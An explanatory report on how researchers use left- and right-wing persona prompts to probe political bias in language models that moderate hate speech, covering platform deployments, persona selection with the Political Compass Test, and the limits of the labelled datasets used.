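# Persona prompting as a test of political bias in language models that moderate content

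## How language models moderate content and what a political persona prompt is

Persona prompting means telling a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write, to respond as a described person would. Researchers have recently used it to look for political bias in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or takes down. They ask a model to judge the same posts once as a left-wing person would and once as a right-wing person would, and count how often its decisions change. The results matter in practice because some of the largest platforms now let language models make these decisions about users' posts.

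### From a post to a decision

A language model that moderates content reads each new post together with an instruction, which the platform or researcher writes once. The model writes a short answer, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", and ordinary software acts on it. Whoever builds the system usually requires a fixed format so that the software doesn't misread the answer. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Queensland experiment in which the model had to return only a field reading "true" or "false". For some sets of posts, it also had to name the target group, meaning the people the post attacks.

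Older automated systems include keyword filters and classifiers. A keyword filter looks for words on a list, and someone has to edit the list to change what it catches. A classifier is a smaller program trained on many posts that people have already labelled. It compares a new post with the patterns in those examples, and changing what it catches generally requires gathering new labels and training it again. With a language model, rewriting the instruction can be enough. A policy prompt is an instruction that gives the model the written rules by which it must judge posts. It appeals to platforms because their rules already exist in ordinary English, which the model can read.

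The platform decides what happens to a post that the model labels "hateful". It can remove the post, demote it (the post stays up but fewer people see it), or put it in a queue for a person to make the final decision. The harm from a biased label depends heavily on that choice. A wrong label takes a minute of a moderator's time if the post goes to a queue, but if the post is removed automatically, its author loses it and has to appeal.

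### Where platforms use language models now

Reddit is the clearest public example of moderation with a policy prompt. In a 2023 filing with the state of California, Reddit explained that it has a company-wide content policy and that volunteer moderators write further rules for their own communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a tool for enforcing these community rules. Moderators write a rule in plain language, and a language model judges whether a post or comment matches the rule's intent. Moderators also choose what a triggered rule does, which can be to "send to queue, filter, or remove", according to a Reddit statement reprinted by Social Media Today. More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by August 2026, when Reddit extended it to all new communities.

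Reddit has disclosed less about its company-wide layer of moderation. The company says it now acts on hate and violence in all English text within five seconds of detection, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. In the same statement, Reddit mentions language models only in connection with fake accounts and coordinated hype, so it is unclear what kind of program makes the decisions about hate.

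Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made the larger change. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on the outside firms that supply human reviewers. Meta did not specify the systems in the announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) both identify them as tools built on large language models. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had early and confidential access to the system.

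By June 2026 AI already did half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's reporting, likewise says that language models had taken over about half of the requests that once went to human reviewers. But it says that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content, so the 90% in Hutchinson's headline may not apply to all of Meta's content review.

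According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the rules, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and make legally required reports to the police. Meta also says that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only once it has consistently done better than current methods. Meta's early published results concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The left and right disagree little about these areas, and good results there are weak evidence of how well the systems moderate hate speech.

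In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays interviews in which Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more real violations, and it called claims of enforcement by political affiliation "baseless". These accounts could both be true, since average performance can improve while the hardest cases get worse. Averages also do not show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect.

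Small differences add up at this scale. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of one hundred billion is a hundred million posts. We can also learn very little from this rate about how the system handles the few posts that people argue over, because nearly all posts are harmless.

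According to TikTok's figures, a person seldom reviews a label before the platform acts on it. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. Global Dating Insights summarised TikTok's European figures for the second half of 2025, when its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These figures cover every kind of automation, so they do not measure TikTok's use of language models.

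The Oversight Board says that other companies are moving in the same direction as Meta, and it sees benefits in this. Language models can explain decisions to users, work in languages that older systems handled badly, and spare human reviewers some of the worst material. But the Board also warns that the models have built-in biases, make things up, and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that it is unclear how they would behave in a crisis.

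### Hate speech as a labelling task

A program that detects hate speech chooses from a fixed set of answers. In the simplest version of the task, it decides only whether a post is hate speech. In a fuller version, it also identifies whom the post attacks and how, whether by slur, mockery, dehumanising language or incitement to violence. Researchers score a model on posts that people have already labelled, and count its answer as correct when it matches the human label.

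This works well for a post that calls for the killing of an ethnic group, but much of what reaches a moderator is less clear. One reader of the sentence "Republicans are too stupid to be allowed to vote" sees contempt for a whole class of people and a wish to strip them of a right, while another sees a coarse political insult that free debate has always had to tolerate, aimed at people who chose their party and can leave it. Neither reader has to be a partisan. They disagree about whom a hate rule should protect and whether it is worse to silence a legitimate opinion or leave abuse in place. When a post attacks a religion, the moderator must also decide whether it attacks the believers. A slur can be an attack, a quotation, or a joke between friends who belong to the group it names, and a moderator who sees the post without the surrounding conversation often cannot tell which.

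Written rules reduce this disagreement without ending it. In 2020 Reddit published a hate rule that protected marginalised and vulnerable groups but not majorities. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* recounts that critics immediately asked whether the rule protected women, who are the majority in most countries, or a religious or ethnic minority that holds political power over everyone else. Reddit rewrote the passage within days. Because the dispute was about what the rule meant, no moderator, human or machine, could have resolved it by following the rule perfectly.

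People who label posts also differ in their judgements. Civelli and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Paula Fortuna and Sérgio Nunes, which found no universal definition of hate speech and inconsistent labels, and a 2022 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues examined how labellers' beliefs and identities shape their decisions. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which professional moderators' decisions varied with their background and political stance. Human moderators are therefore not neutral either, but a language model with a political leaning may replace thousands of moderators whose leanings differ and apply its own leaning everywhere.

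### Adding a persona

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person would. The persona is political when researchers choose or write the description so that the model expresses a particular political position. The two prompts below illustrate the difference. They are simplified, but the persona is one the Queensland team used.

| Plain moderation prompt | The same prompt with a political persona |
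|---|---|
| Decide whether the post below is hate speech. Reply only with "true" or "false".<br><br>Post: [text of the post] | Take the perspective of this person: "A socialist advocate who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality and exploitation".<br><br>Decide whether the post below is hate speech. Reply only with "true" or "false".<br><br>Post: [text of the post] |

The baseline is a plain prompt, which gives the same model the same task without a persona. Any experiment of this kind needs a baseline to show which way, and how far, a persona has shifted the model's output.

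One added sentence changes the model's task. With the plain prompt, the model has to judge whether a post is hate speech. With the Queensland template, it has to judge whether the persona would consider the post hate speech, reflecting the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". The template gives no definition of hate speech to constrain the answer. A model that follows this instruction well is predicting an imagined person's opinion, biases included, rather than applying a rule.

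People have also given models personas for many purposes other than testing political bias. Some hoped that telling a model it was an expert would improve its answers, but Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on factual questions in a 2024 study and found no improvement. Leon Fröhling and colleagues gave models invented personas so that the models would label data from a wider range of viewpoints. Social scientists have also tried to use personas to simulate survey respondents.

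Researchers who study political bias use personas largely because the alternatives have drawbacks. They can ask a model for its political opinions directly, but Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the answers shift with small changes of wording. They can train a model further on partisan text and observe how it behaves, as Shangbin Feng and colleagues did in 2023, but training is expensive and it is hard to see what the training changed. A persona adds one sentence to the instruction and leaves the model, the posts and the rest of the instruction as they were. If the decisions change, that sentence must be the cause, though the change could come from its length or phrasing rather than its politics. The method is easy to repeat with hundreds of personas on the same posts. It also imitates something that could happen in practice, since a company that adapts a moderation model to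 its own needs also does so through the written instruction. Civelli and colleagues make this point when they warn that persona prompting is "not a neutral interface for customization".

### Three questions for a persona test

Researchers can put three questions to such a test, and each calls for a different comparison.

A model is steerable if its decisions change when its instructions change. To measure steerability, researchers compare the model's decisions under one persona with its decisions under another, or with the baseline.

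A default leaning is a political slant that a model shows when it has no persona. It has to be measured from the baseline runs, which use no persona, and this requires a standard for comparison. If a model labels 30% of posts hateful, we cannot tell whether it leans left or right without knowing how a fair moderator would have labeled the same posts.

To find out whether a model treats attacks on the left and the right unequally, researchers have to sort its decisions by target group. The cleanest method is a paired-post test, which changes only the political group named in a post, such as "Democrats" to "Republicans", and checks whether the decision changes. Researchers can run the test with or without a persona. Existing moderation rules require similar even-handedness. Meta said in March 2026 that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement of the American right, and Antifa,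 a movement of the anti-fascist left, when a post also contains signals of a threat. A model that enforces this rule has to recognise threats equally well in both cases.

How much a persona changes a model's labels does not show whether the model is biased without one. For example, two imaginary models each review 100 attacks on the left and the same 100 attacks rewritten to name the right. With no persona, the first model labels 60 of each set hateful. When told to be left-wing, it labels 70 of the attacks on the left and 50 of the attacks on the right hateful, and when told to be right-wing, it reverses those numbers. It is easy to steer, but it treats both sides equally on these posts when it has no persona. The second model labels 70 of the attacks on the left and 50 of the attacks on the right hateful, with or without a persona. A test that measured only differences between personas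 would not detect this bias, even though the second model is the one that would treat users unfairly on a platform that uses no personas.

Civelli and colleagues found that political personas barely changed the models' overall accuracy but did shift which posts the models labelled hateful. In the two larger text-only models, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged attacks on their own side more readily than the opposing personas did. Gianluca Demartini, the professor who led the team, said in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that "there is an underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives". His warning is about language models in general, but the experiment measured how they behave when assigned a political persona.

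## Choosing political personas and checking that the model adopts them

A persona test requires descriptions of left-wing and right-wing people and some evidence that the model answers in character. Civelli and colleagues used a political questionnaire both to choose the personas and to check that the models adopted them. They had each model answer it as each of 200,000 imaginary people and kept the personas whose answers were most extreme. The method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but some of the personas it selects are odd.

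### From a description to a point on a map

The personas come from PersonaHub, a collection of over a billion short character descriptions that Tencent AI Lab generated from web data, according to *Polypersona* (2025). The Queensland team used a public sample of 200,000. A typical entry is a single phrase, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) grouped the same sample by theme and found that 11% belonged to a cluster about politics, law and the military. The clusters about history, parents, business and sport were similar in size. For most entries, the model therefore has to infer a persona's politics from a job or hobby.

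The questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social score from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). Together, the scores place each respondent in one of four quadrants: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left or authoritarian right.

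Civelli and colleagues put one statement and one persona into each prompt and told the model to return only one of the four answers. They did this with six models and collected 12.4 million answers from each. The answers gave every persona a position on each model's map. Two models can play the same persona differently, so each position describes a persona as played by one model.

### Keeping the extremes

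The team wanted personas that were far from the centre of the map and also clearly inside one quadrant. They ranked the personas in each quadrant by a score:

S = (1 − w)E + w(1 − A), with w = 0.4

E is the persona's distance from the centre, and A is its distance from the quadrant's diagonal, where the economic and social scores are equally strong. The team divided each distance by the largest such distance in the same quadrant, so E and A both run from 0 to 1. A persona therefore has a high S if it is far from the centre and close to the diagonal.

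In an invented example, the libertarian-left quadrant contains one persona at (−8, −6) and another at (−9, −1). No other persona there is further from the centre than the first or further from the diagonal than the second.

| | Persona at (−8, −6) | Persona at (−9, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | √(64 + 36) = 10 | √(81 + 1) = 9.06 |
| Distance from the diagonal | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 8/√2 = 5.66 |
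| E | 10/10 = 1 | 9.06/10 = 0.91 |
| A | 1.41/5.66 = 0.25 | 5.66/5.66 = 1 |
| S | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 |

The two are almost equally far from the centre, but the persona at (−9, −1) scores much lower because its social views are close to neutral. A drawback of the formula is that a mild persona at (−2, −2) would rank above the one at (−9, −1), because it sits exactly on the diagonal and scores 0.57.

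Mild personas are most likely to be selected in quadrants where a model produces few extreme ones. Bernardelle and colleagues divided the map into small squares and counted how many contained at least one persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that the moderation experiment also used, personas occupied 57% of the squares in the libertarian-left quadrant and only 12% in the authoritarian-left quadrant. Civelli and colleagues still took 100 personas from each quadrant.

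The researchers built two sets of 400 personas for every model. The first set, the 100 highest scorers from each quadrant, judged general hate speech and hateful memes. For the second set, which judged posts attacking political groups, the researchers ignored the social score S and took the 200 personas with the lowest economic scores and the 200 with the highest. The persona at (−9, −1) would therefore rank ahead of the one at (−8, −6), and the "left" group can contain both anarchists and admirers of a strong state.

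### Who gets selected

Civelli and colleagues published three examples from each quadrant, and only some are what a reader would expect. The libertarian-left personas include a graduate student who organises protests for fair working conditions and the socialist critic of free trade mentioned earlier, but also a sports fan "who doesn't follow college basketball". The authoritarian-left personas include a military strategist who believes in a strong defence and a school principal who resists change, and neither description contains anything left-wing. One of the libertarian-right personas is a department head with doubts about e-learning.

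The selection score depends only on the model's answers, so nothing in the procedure checks whether the description has any political content. When it has none, the model probably falls back on whatever leaning it already has. Bernardelle and colleagues found that most personas landed in the libertarian-left quadrant in all seven models they tested, so a description about basketball could easily land there too. We cannot tell from twelve examples how many of the 400 personas lack political content. For those that do, any change in moderation decisions comes from an irrelevant sentence but is counted as an effect of left-wing politics.

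Stereotypes are another problem. In the same study, personas with a business theme landed further to the economic right than average, while those with a history theme landed further left. A few statements, including one on whether land should be a commodity, accounted for most of the gap. The far-right set of personas is therefore likely to contain many business people, so comparing left with right partly means comparing occupations. The published libertarian-right examples include a fuel broker and a telecommunications representative. It would be sensible to have a person read the descriptions and remove those with no recognisable politics, which would take an hour or two for 400 of them.

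Each model judged posts using personas that were extreme for that model, so the personas differed between models. The experiment needed this because a description that makes one model answer like a committed socialist may leave another near the centre. But the different personas make the models hard to compare. If Llama 3.1 70B reacts more strongly to politics than Llama 3.1 8B, the cause could be its larger size or its different personas.

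The larger model's personas may well be more extreme. Bernardelle and colleagues report that personas covered 49% of the map for Llama 3.1 70B and 35% for the 8B version. More extreme personas, rather than model size itself, could therefore explain the Queensland finding that only the two larger text models defended their own political side. Running every model on one shared list of personas, as well as on its own list, would separate the two explanations.

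### Labels, descriptions and labelled personas

Researchers can avoid the search by telling the model its politics, either with a bare label such as "a Marxist" or with a rich description of what the person believes about the economy, authority and personal freedom. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, using five wordings of each in eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families.

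Political instructions can move a model a long way across the map. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. In the larger models, rich descriptions generally pushed economic scores closer to the extremes than labels did. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the length of the description made no difference. Debevc and colleagues think small models may be unable to combine a long description with each statement, but they accept that training or the particular wording could also explain the result.

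Labels that name a social identity without stating a political view are much less dependable. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, scored models on a scale from −1 to +1 using the same 62 statements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was a "person of white ethnicity" moved its economic score 0.61 to the right. No ethnic label changed Llama 4's economic score. A researcher who used such labels as stand-ins for political views would conclude that Llama 4 cannot be steered, even though the model may just not associate those labels with political views.

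Rich descriptions can give away the answers. If a description says that a person wants lower taxes and harsher sentences, a model that then agrees with statements supporting both has shown only that it can follow instructions. In a moderation test, a description that mentions immigrants or free speech comes close to telling the model which label to choose. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing synthetic personas as shallow and offers much fuller profiles, but most of the added detail, such as habits and family history, is irrelevant here and could affect the model's decisions in unintended ways.

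The cleanest of these designs adds a political label to an existing persona. "A retired Olympic athlete" becomes "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete" in one condition and "a left leaning libertarian retired Olympic athlete" in the other. The occupation is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference between them. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) tested this design with 200,000 personas on four small models. The 2025 study repeated the test on the same four models and three larger ones. The table gives the average movement on the economic axis, then on the social axis.

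| Model | Right-authoritarian label, 2024 | Right-authoritarian label, 2025 | Left-libertarian label, 2024 | Left-libertarian label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18, +2.26 | +1.42, +2.66 | −2.18, −1.57 | +0.68, −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19, +3.20 | +4.52, +3.71 | +0.16, +0.68 | −0.74, −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.29, +2.44 | +1.59, +1.36 | −0.15, +0.47 | +2.83, −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60, +1.13 | +1.82, +1.83 | −1.99, −1.27 | +1.12, −1.09 |
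| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | +4.67, +7.18 | not tested | −1.02, −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | +5.20, +6.87 | not tested | −0.90, −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not tested | +5.55, +6.88 | not tested | −1.77, −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label always moved models in the intended direction, and it moved the three large models about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social axis. The left-libertarian label also moved those three models in the intended direction, but only by 1 to 2.4 points, because they started on the libertarian left and had less room to move in that direction.

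This imbalance makes moderation tests harder to interpret. Suppose a right-wing persona changes a model's labels twice as much as a left-wing persona does. The model might be more responsive to right-wing views about hate speech, or the right-wing persona might have moved it further from its default position. Researchers who compare each persona with the no-persona baseline need to report how far each persona moved the model on the questionnaire.

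The small models' results are harder to interpret. With the left-libertarian label, Mistral and Zephyr moved about 2 points to the left in the 2024 study but to the right in the 2025 study. Between the studies, the team tidied up the persona descriptions, changed "left libertarian" to "left leaning libertarian" and used software that blocks every output except the four permitted answers. Any of these changes might explain the reversal. The word "libertarian" may also have contributed, because in American usage it often means a supporter of free markets. A label that people read as left-wing may therefore push a small model to the right, so researchers have to check the label on the model they intend to use.

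### Testing the questionnaire

The Political Compass Test is a reasonable check on labels and rich descriptions, because researchers write these before they see any answers. But Civelli and colleagues chose the Queensland personas for their scores on the test, so those scores were bound to look impressive and are not independent evidence that the model adopted the politics described.

The scores also depend on a formula that the website does not publish. Debevc and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the site and fitting a model to the results. Their version predicts the official scores to within a few thousandths of a point. Eighteen of the statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. One statement, about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither. To compensate for their smaller number, the economic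 statements carry more weight. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47 points.

The economic score is therefore the noisier of the two. Random answers average out at the centre, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. By a rough calculation from these figures, if 200,000 respondents answered at random, the 200 furthest to the left would all have economic scores of about −6 or lower and would look like committed socialists. Models don't answer at random, and real political differences will account for many of the extreme scores, but taking the top 200 from such a large pool still favours personas whose scores are extreme partly by accident. This matters most for the political posts, because Civelli and colleagues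 chose those personas by the economic axis alone. Asking the selected personas the same questions again in different words would show which of them had extreme scores by accident.

The order of the answers can also distort the scores. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chose the first option would score about (0, +4.36), which is clearly authoritarian. On the economic axis, agreement counts as right-wing for nine statements and left-wing for the other nine, so constant answers cancel out. On the social axis, the split is 31 to 12, so constant answers push the score in one direction. Debevc and colleagues give the first option as "strongly disagree", which is puzzling because most of the social statements express the authoritarian view, and the figure would make more sense for a model that always strongly agreed. In either case, the error is larger than the 2.66 points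 by which the right-authoritarian label moved Mistral in 2025.

The remedy is to ask each question with the options in different orders and average the results. If a model has a fixed preference for one place in the list, averaging brings its score back to the centre. Debevc and colleagues used four orders, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used two. The Queensland prompt listed the options in one fixed order.

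A score near the centre is ambiguous for the same reason. It could come from a moderate model, one that guesses, or one that ignores the statements and follows the format. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues counted how often individual answers pointed towards the assigned persona's quadrant, where chance is 0.50. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.50 for every persona on both axes. It sits at the centre of the map because it does not answer the questions consistently, so it would be useless in a persona experiment.

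Larger models did much better, with one striking exception. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

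Models told to be authoritarian and left-wing adopted the left-wing positions but not the authoritarian ones. On average, across the seven models other than the smallest, answers matched the persona's direction 74% of the time on economic statements but only 48% of the time on social ones, no better than chance. Refusals don't explain this, since a search of the models' written explanations found them in about one in 2,500.

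Those explanations suggest a possible cause of the failure. Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian leftist, rejected a statement about racial superiority in the name of socialist equality. It also rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but a believer in one-party socialist rule could easily give the first. Part of the failure may therefore come from the questionnaire, which treats racism as a sign of authoritarian views. Debevc and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and they also mention gaps in the training data and the effects of safety training.

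In the Queensland experiment, this problem casts most doubt on the 100 authoritarian-left personas in the general hate-speech test. They scored as authoritarian, but the published examples suggest that some did so because of military or traditionalist attitudes, with little left-wing content. The problem is less likely to affect the test on political posts, because it compared only the economic extremes.

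Asking the model a separate question can supply the independent check that the Queensland design lacks. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how personas react to posts by Spanish party leaders, asked each persona to place itself on a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right). The persona descriptions listed values but no political label, and the prompts for judging posts left out the resulting number. The placements mostly followed the values as one would expect from surveys of real people. This does not establish whether the personas resemble real partisans in other respects.

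Self-placement can mislead too, because a model may misjudge where the centre is. Debevc and colleagues found that a model told to be a centrist stayed close to its position with no persona. Gemma 3 27B chose the two "strongly" options much less often as a centrist, but its answers leaned towards the libertarian left about as consistently as they did without a persona. A persona that places itself at 5 out of 10 may therefore give noticeably left-wing answers to particular questions. Keeping only the personas that pass both checks would be safer than relying on either one.

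### The objection to forced answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, object to making models fill in this questionnaire. People don't normally ask a chatbot to choose one of four answers to a political statement. The answers changed substantially when the researchers stopped forcing models to choose. They also changed with the method of forcing, and when the models could reply at length. It is hard to call a result the model's opinion when it depends this much on how the question is asked.

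*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) adds a different reason for doubt. The researchers trained several models further on eight datasets, on the theory that new information should shift a model's politics as it can shift a person's. Across about 3,000 tests, the type of dataset had no significant effect. The questionnaire may not measure anything like a political outlook, or the extra training may have been too weak to change one.

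In response, some researchers have kept the statements but changed how they ask about them. *POW* (2025) used an indirect method that lets a model reason about each of the 62 statements. It tested 27 models from eight providers and reports that the method reduced refusals. Debevc and colleagues kept the forced choice for their main experiment but asked in 300 different ways, varying the language, instructions, answer format and option order, and averaged the results. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so a single run in English can be off by at least that much.

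Bernardelle and colleagues defend the forced format by arguing that open-ended answers to millions of prompts would cost too much to generate, and by citing earlier work by David Rozado, which found that models lean the same way on a range of political tests. They also measured the instability by rewording the instructions for 20,000 personas. The average position moved by between 0.3 and 1.6 points, depending on the model, and larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. An error of that size is tolerable when measuring the shift of 5 to 7 points that the right-authoritarian label produced in large models, but not the shift of 1 or 2 points from the left-libertarian label.

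The objection weakens claims about what a model believes more than it weakens the case for using the questionnaire to sort personas. Researchers need only a rough division into left and right to choose personas, and random mistakes will usually make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect of politics. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the questionnaire keeps placing business people on the right and activists on the left, the two groups may label posts differently for reasons that have little to do with ideology.

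## Choosing the posts and writing the moderation prompt

The choice of posts and the wording of the moderation prompt both limit what a persona test can show. In the only Queensland test on attacks against political groups, every post already had the label "hateful", so the test could not show whether the model wrongly flags harmless posts. The prompt also told the model to adopt the persona's biases, which makes it hard to tell whether biased judgments reflect the model's own bias or the instruction.

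### Four collections of posts

The four collections below come from two of the Queensland team's persona experiments on moderation. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, February 2025) used only images with text. The October 2025 study added written posts.

| Collection | What the team used | Who labelled it | Attacks on political groups |
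|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-Identity | 10,000 written posts (October) | Annotators from four older projects | No |
| Facebook Hateful Memes | 1,000 memes (February), 458 memes (October) | Annotators trained on Facebook's definition of hate speech | No |
| MMHS150K | 1,000 tweets with images (February) | Paid online workers | No separate category |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 688 Reddit entries (October) | 12 trained annotators | All of them |

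In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built the Hate-Identity dataset from older collections of news comments and social media posts. They fixed the share of hateful posts at 30% and covered ten target groups: women, men, Black people, white people, Asian people, Latino people, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, Christians, and LGBTQ+ people. They included no political groups because none had enough hateful posts.

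Hate-Identity contains both hateful and harmless posts, so it can show whether a persona makes a model flag posts more readily in general, and whether the extra flags are mistakes. It is less useful for comparing target groups, because posts about women make up 29% of the test posts and posts about Christians only 2%. A random draw of 10,000 would contain roughly 60 hateful posts about Christians, and similar numbers about men and white people. These samples are small for testing whether right-wing personas defend these three groups, as one might expect them to.

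Facebook's researchers created the 10,000 memes so that the hate often depends on the picture and caption together. MMHS150K consists of real tweets that Gomez, Gibert and colleagues (2019) collected for *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications*. Neither dataset is much use for studying how a model treats attacks on political parties.

### Labels are judgements

The human labels that serve as right answers record what particular people decided under particular instructions, and the instructions differed.

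Hate-Identity shows that labels can depend heavily on the choice of cut-off. To get yes-or-no labels, Yoder and colleagues counted a news comment as hateful if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. They used an offensiveness score for another source, and for a third they counted a post as hateful if any one annotator had called it hate. A comment can be toxic or offensive without being hate speech, so a persona with a narrow idea of hate speech will be marked wrong on posts where its answer is defensible. Yoder and colleagues acknowledge that their labels capture "simply what annotators have identified as hate speech".

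Three annotators rated each meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful, or unsure, according to *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that people who later tried the task matched the official labels 84.7% of the time. Even with a definition and training, then, people disagree with the labels on about one meme in seven.

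The labels in MMHS150K are much less reliable. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The original annotators' kappa was 0.15. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) reports that more experienced annotators relabelled 5,000 of the tweets, with a kappa nearly three times as high.

In the February experiment, the model matched the MMHS150K labels about 60% of the time, with or without personas. But about 75% of the full collection is labeled "not hateful", according to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), so a program that never flagged anything would probably have scored higher. We can't tell from this whether the model or the labels were at fault.

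### The political posts

The Contextual Abuse Dataset had the most careful labelling of the four. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) took Reddit threads from 16 communities where they expected a lot of abuse. Two annotators judged each entry separately, with the earlier thread in view, and the group then discussed every disagreement with an expert. Before those discussions, agreement between annotators (kappa) on abuse aimed at political parties and other voluntary groups was only 0.453. The paper gives the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and nationality, but not their politics. Seven of the eleven who answered were British, although much of the material concerns American parties.

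The Queensland team obtained the political posts through SubData, a software library that puts ten collections into a common format. The library contains 852,433 items, of which only 688 attack political groups (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024, *SubData*). All 688 come from the Contextual Abuse Dataset, so the team had little choice. SubData counts a post once for each group it attacks, so there may be fewer than 688 distinct posts. It also copies the original labels without checking them.

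Vidgen and colleagues labelled attacks on parties and political camps as "affiliation-directed abuse", which covers negativity towards groups that people more or less choose to join. They kept this separate from abuse aimed at identities such as race or religion. One of their invented examples is "So sick of these undesirable leftist fools", which many people would call rude but not hateful. Threats and dehumanising language make up less than 5% of the affiliation-directed labels. Civelli and colleagues treat all 688 items as hateful, although Vidgen and colleagues did not ask whether these posts were hate speech. Some of the attacks counted as missed in their results are therefore posts that a reasonable moderator would leave up.

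Some of the abuse is also recognizable only in the context of the thread. For 24% of the affiliation-directed labels, the annotators relied on earlier messages, for instance when a reply cheered on somebody else's threat. The Queensland prompt contained only the entry itself, without the thread. If the same rate holds for the political posts, about 170 of them are unclear or look harmless on their own. The target can also be hard to identify. Vidgen and colleagues point out that "orange man bad" looks like an attack on Donald Trump, but people use it to mock his left-wing opponents.

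Finally, the published detection rates imply that most of the posts attack the left. With right-wing personas, the model Qwen2.5 32B flagged 39.6% of all the posts. It flagged at least 35.1% of the attacks on each left-wing group and at least 50.4% of the attacks on each right-wing group, so attacks on the right can make up no more than about 30% of the set. An overall detection rate therefore mostly reflects attacks on the left, and researchers should compare personas within each target group instead.

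### No fair criticism to get wrong

The set's biggest weakness is that it has no harmless posts, so a persona that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The test can show that a left-wing persona overlooks attacks on Republicans, subject to the doubts about the labels, but it can't show whether that persona flags legitimate criticism of Democrats.

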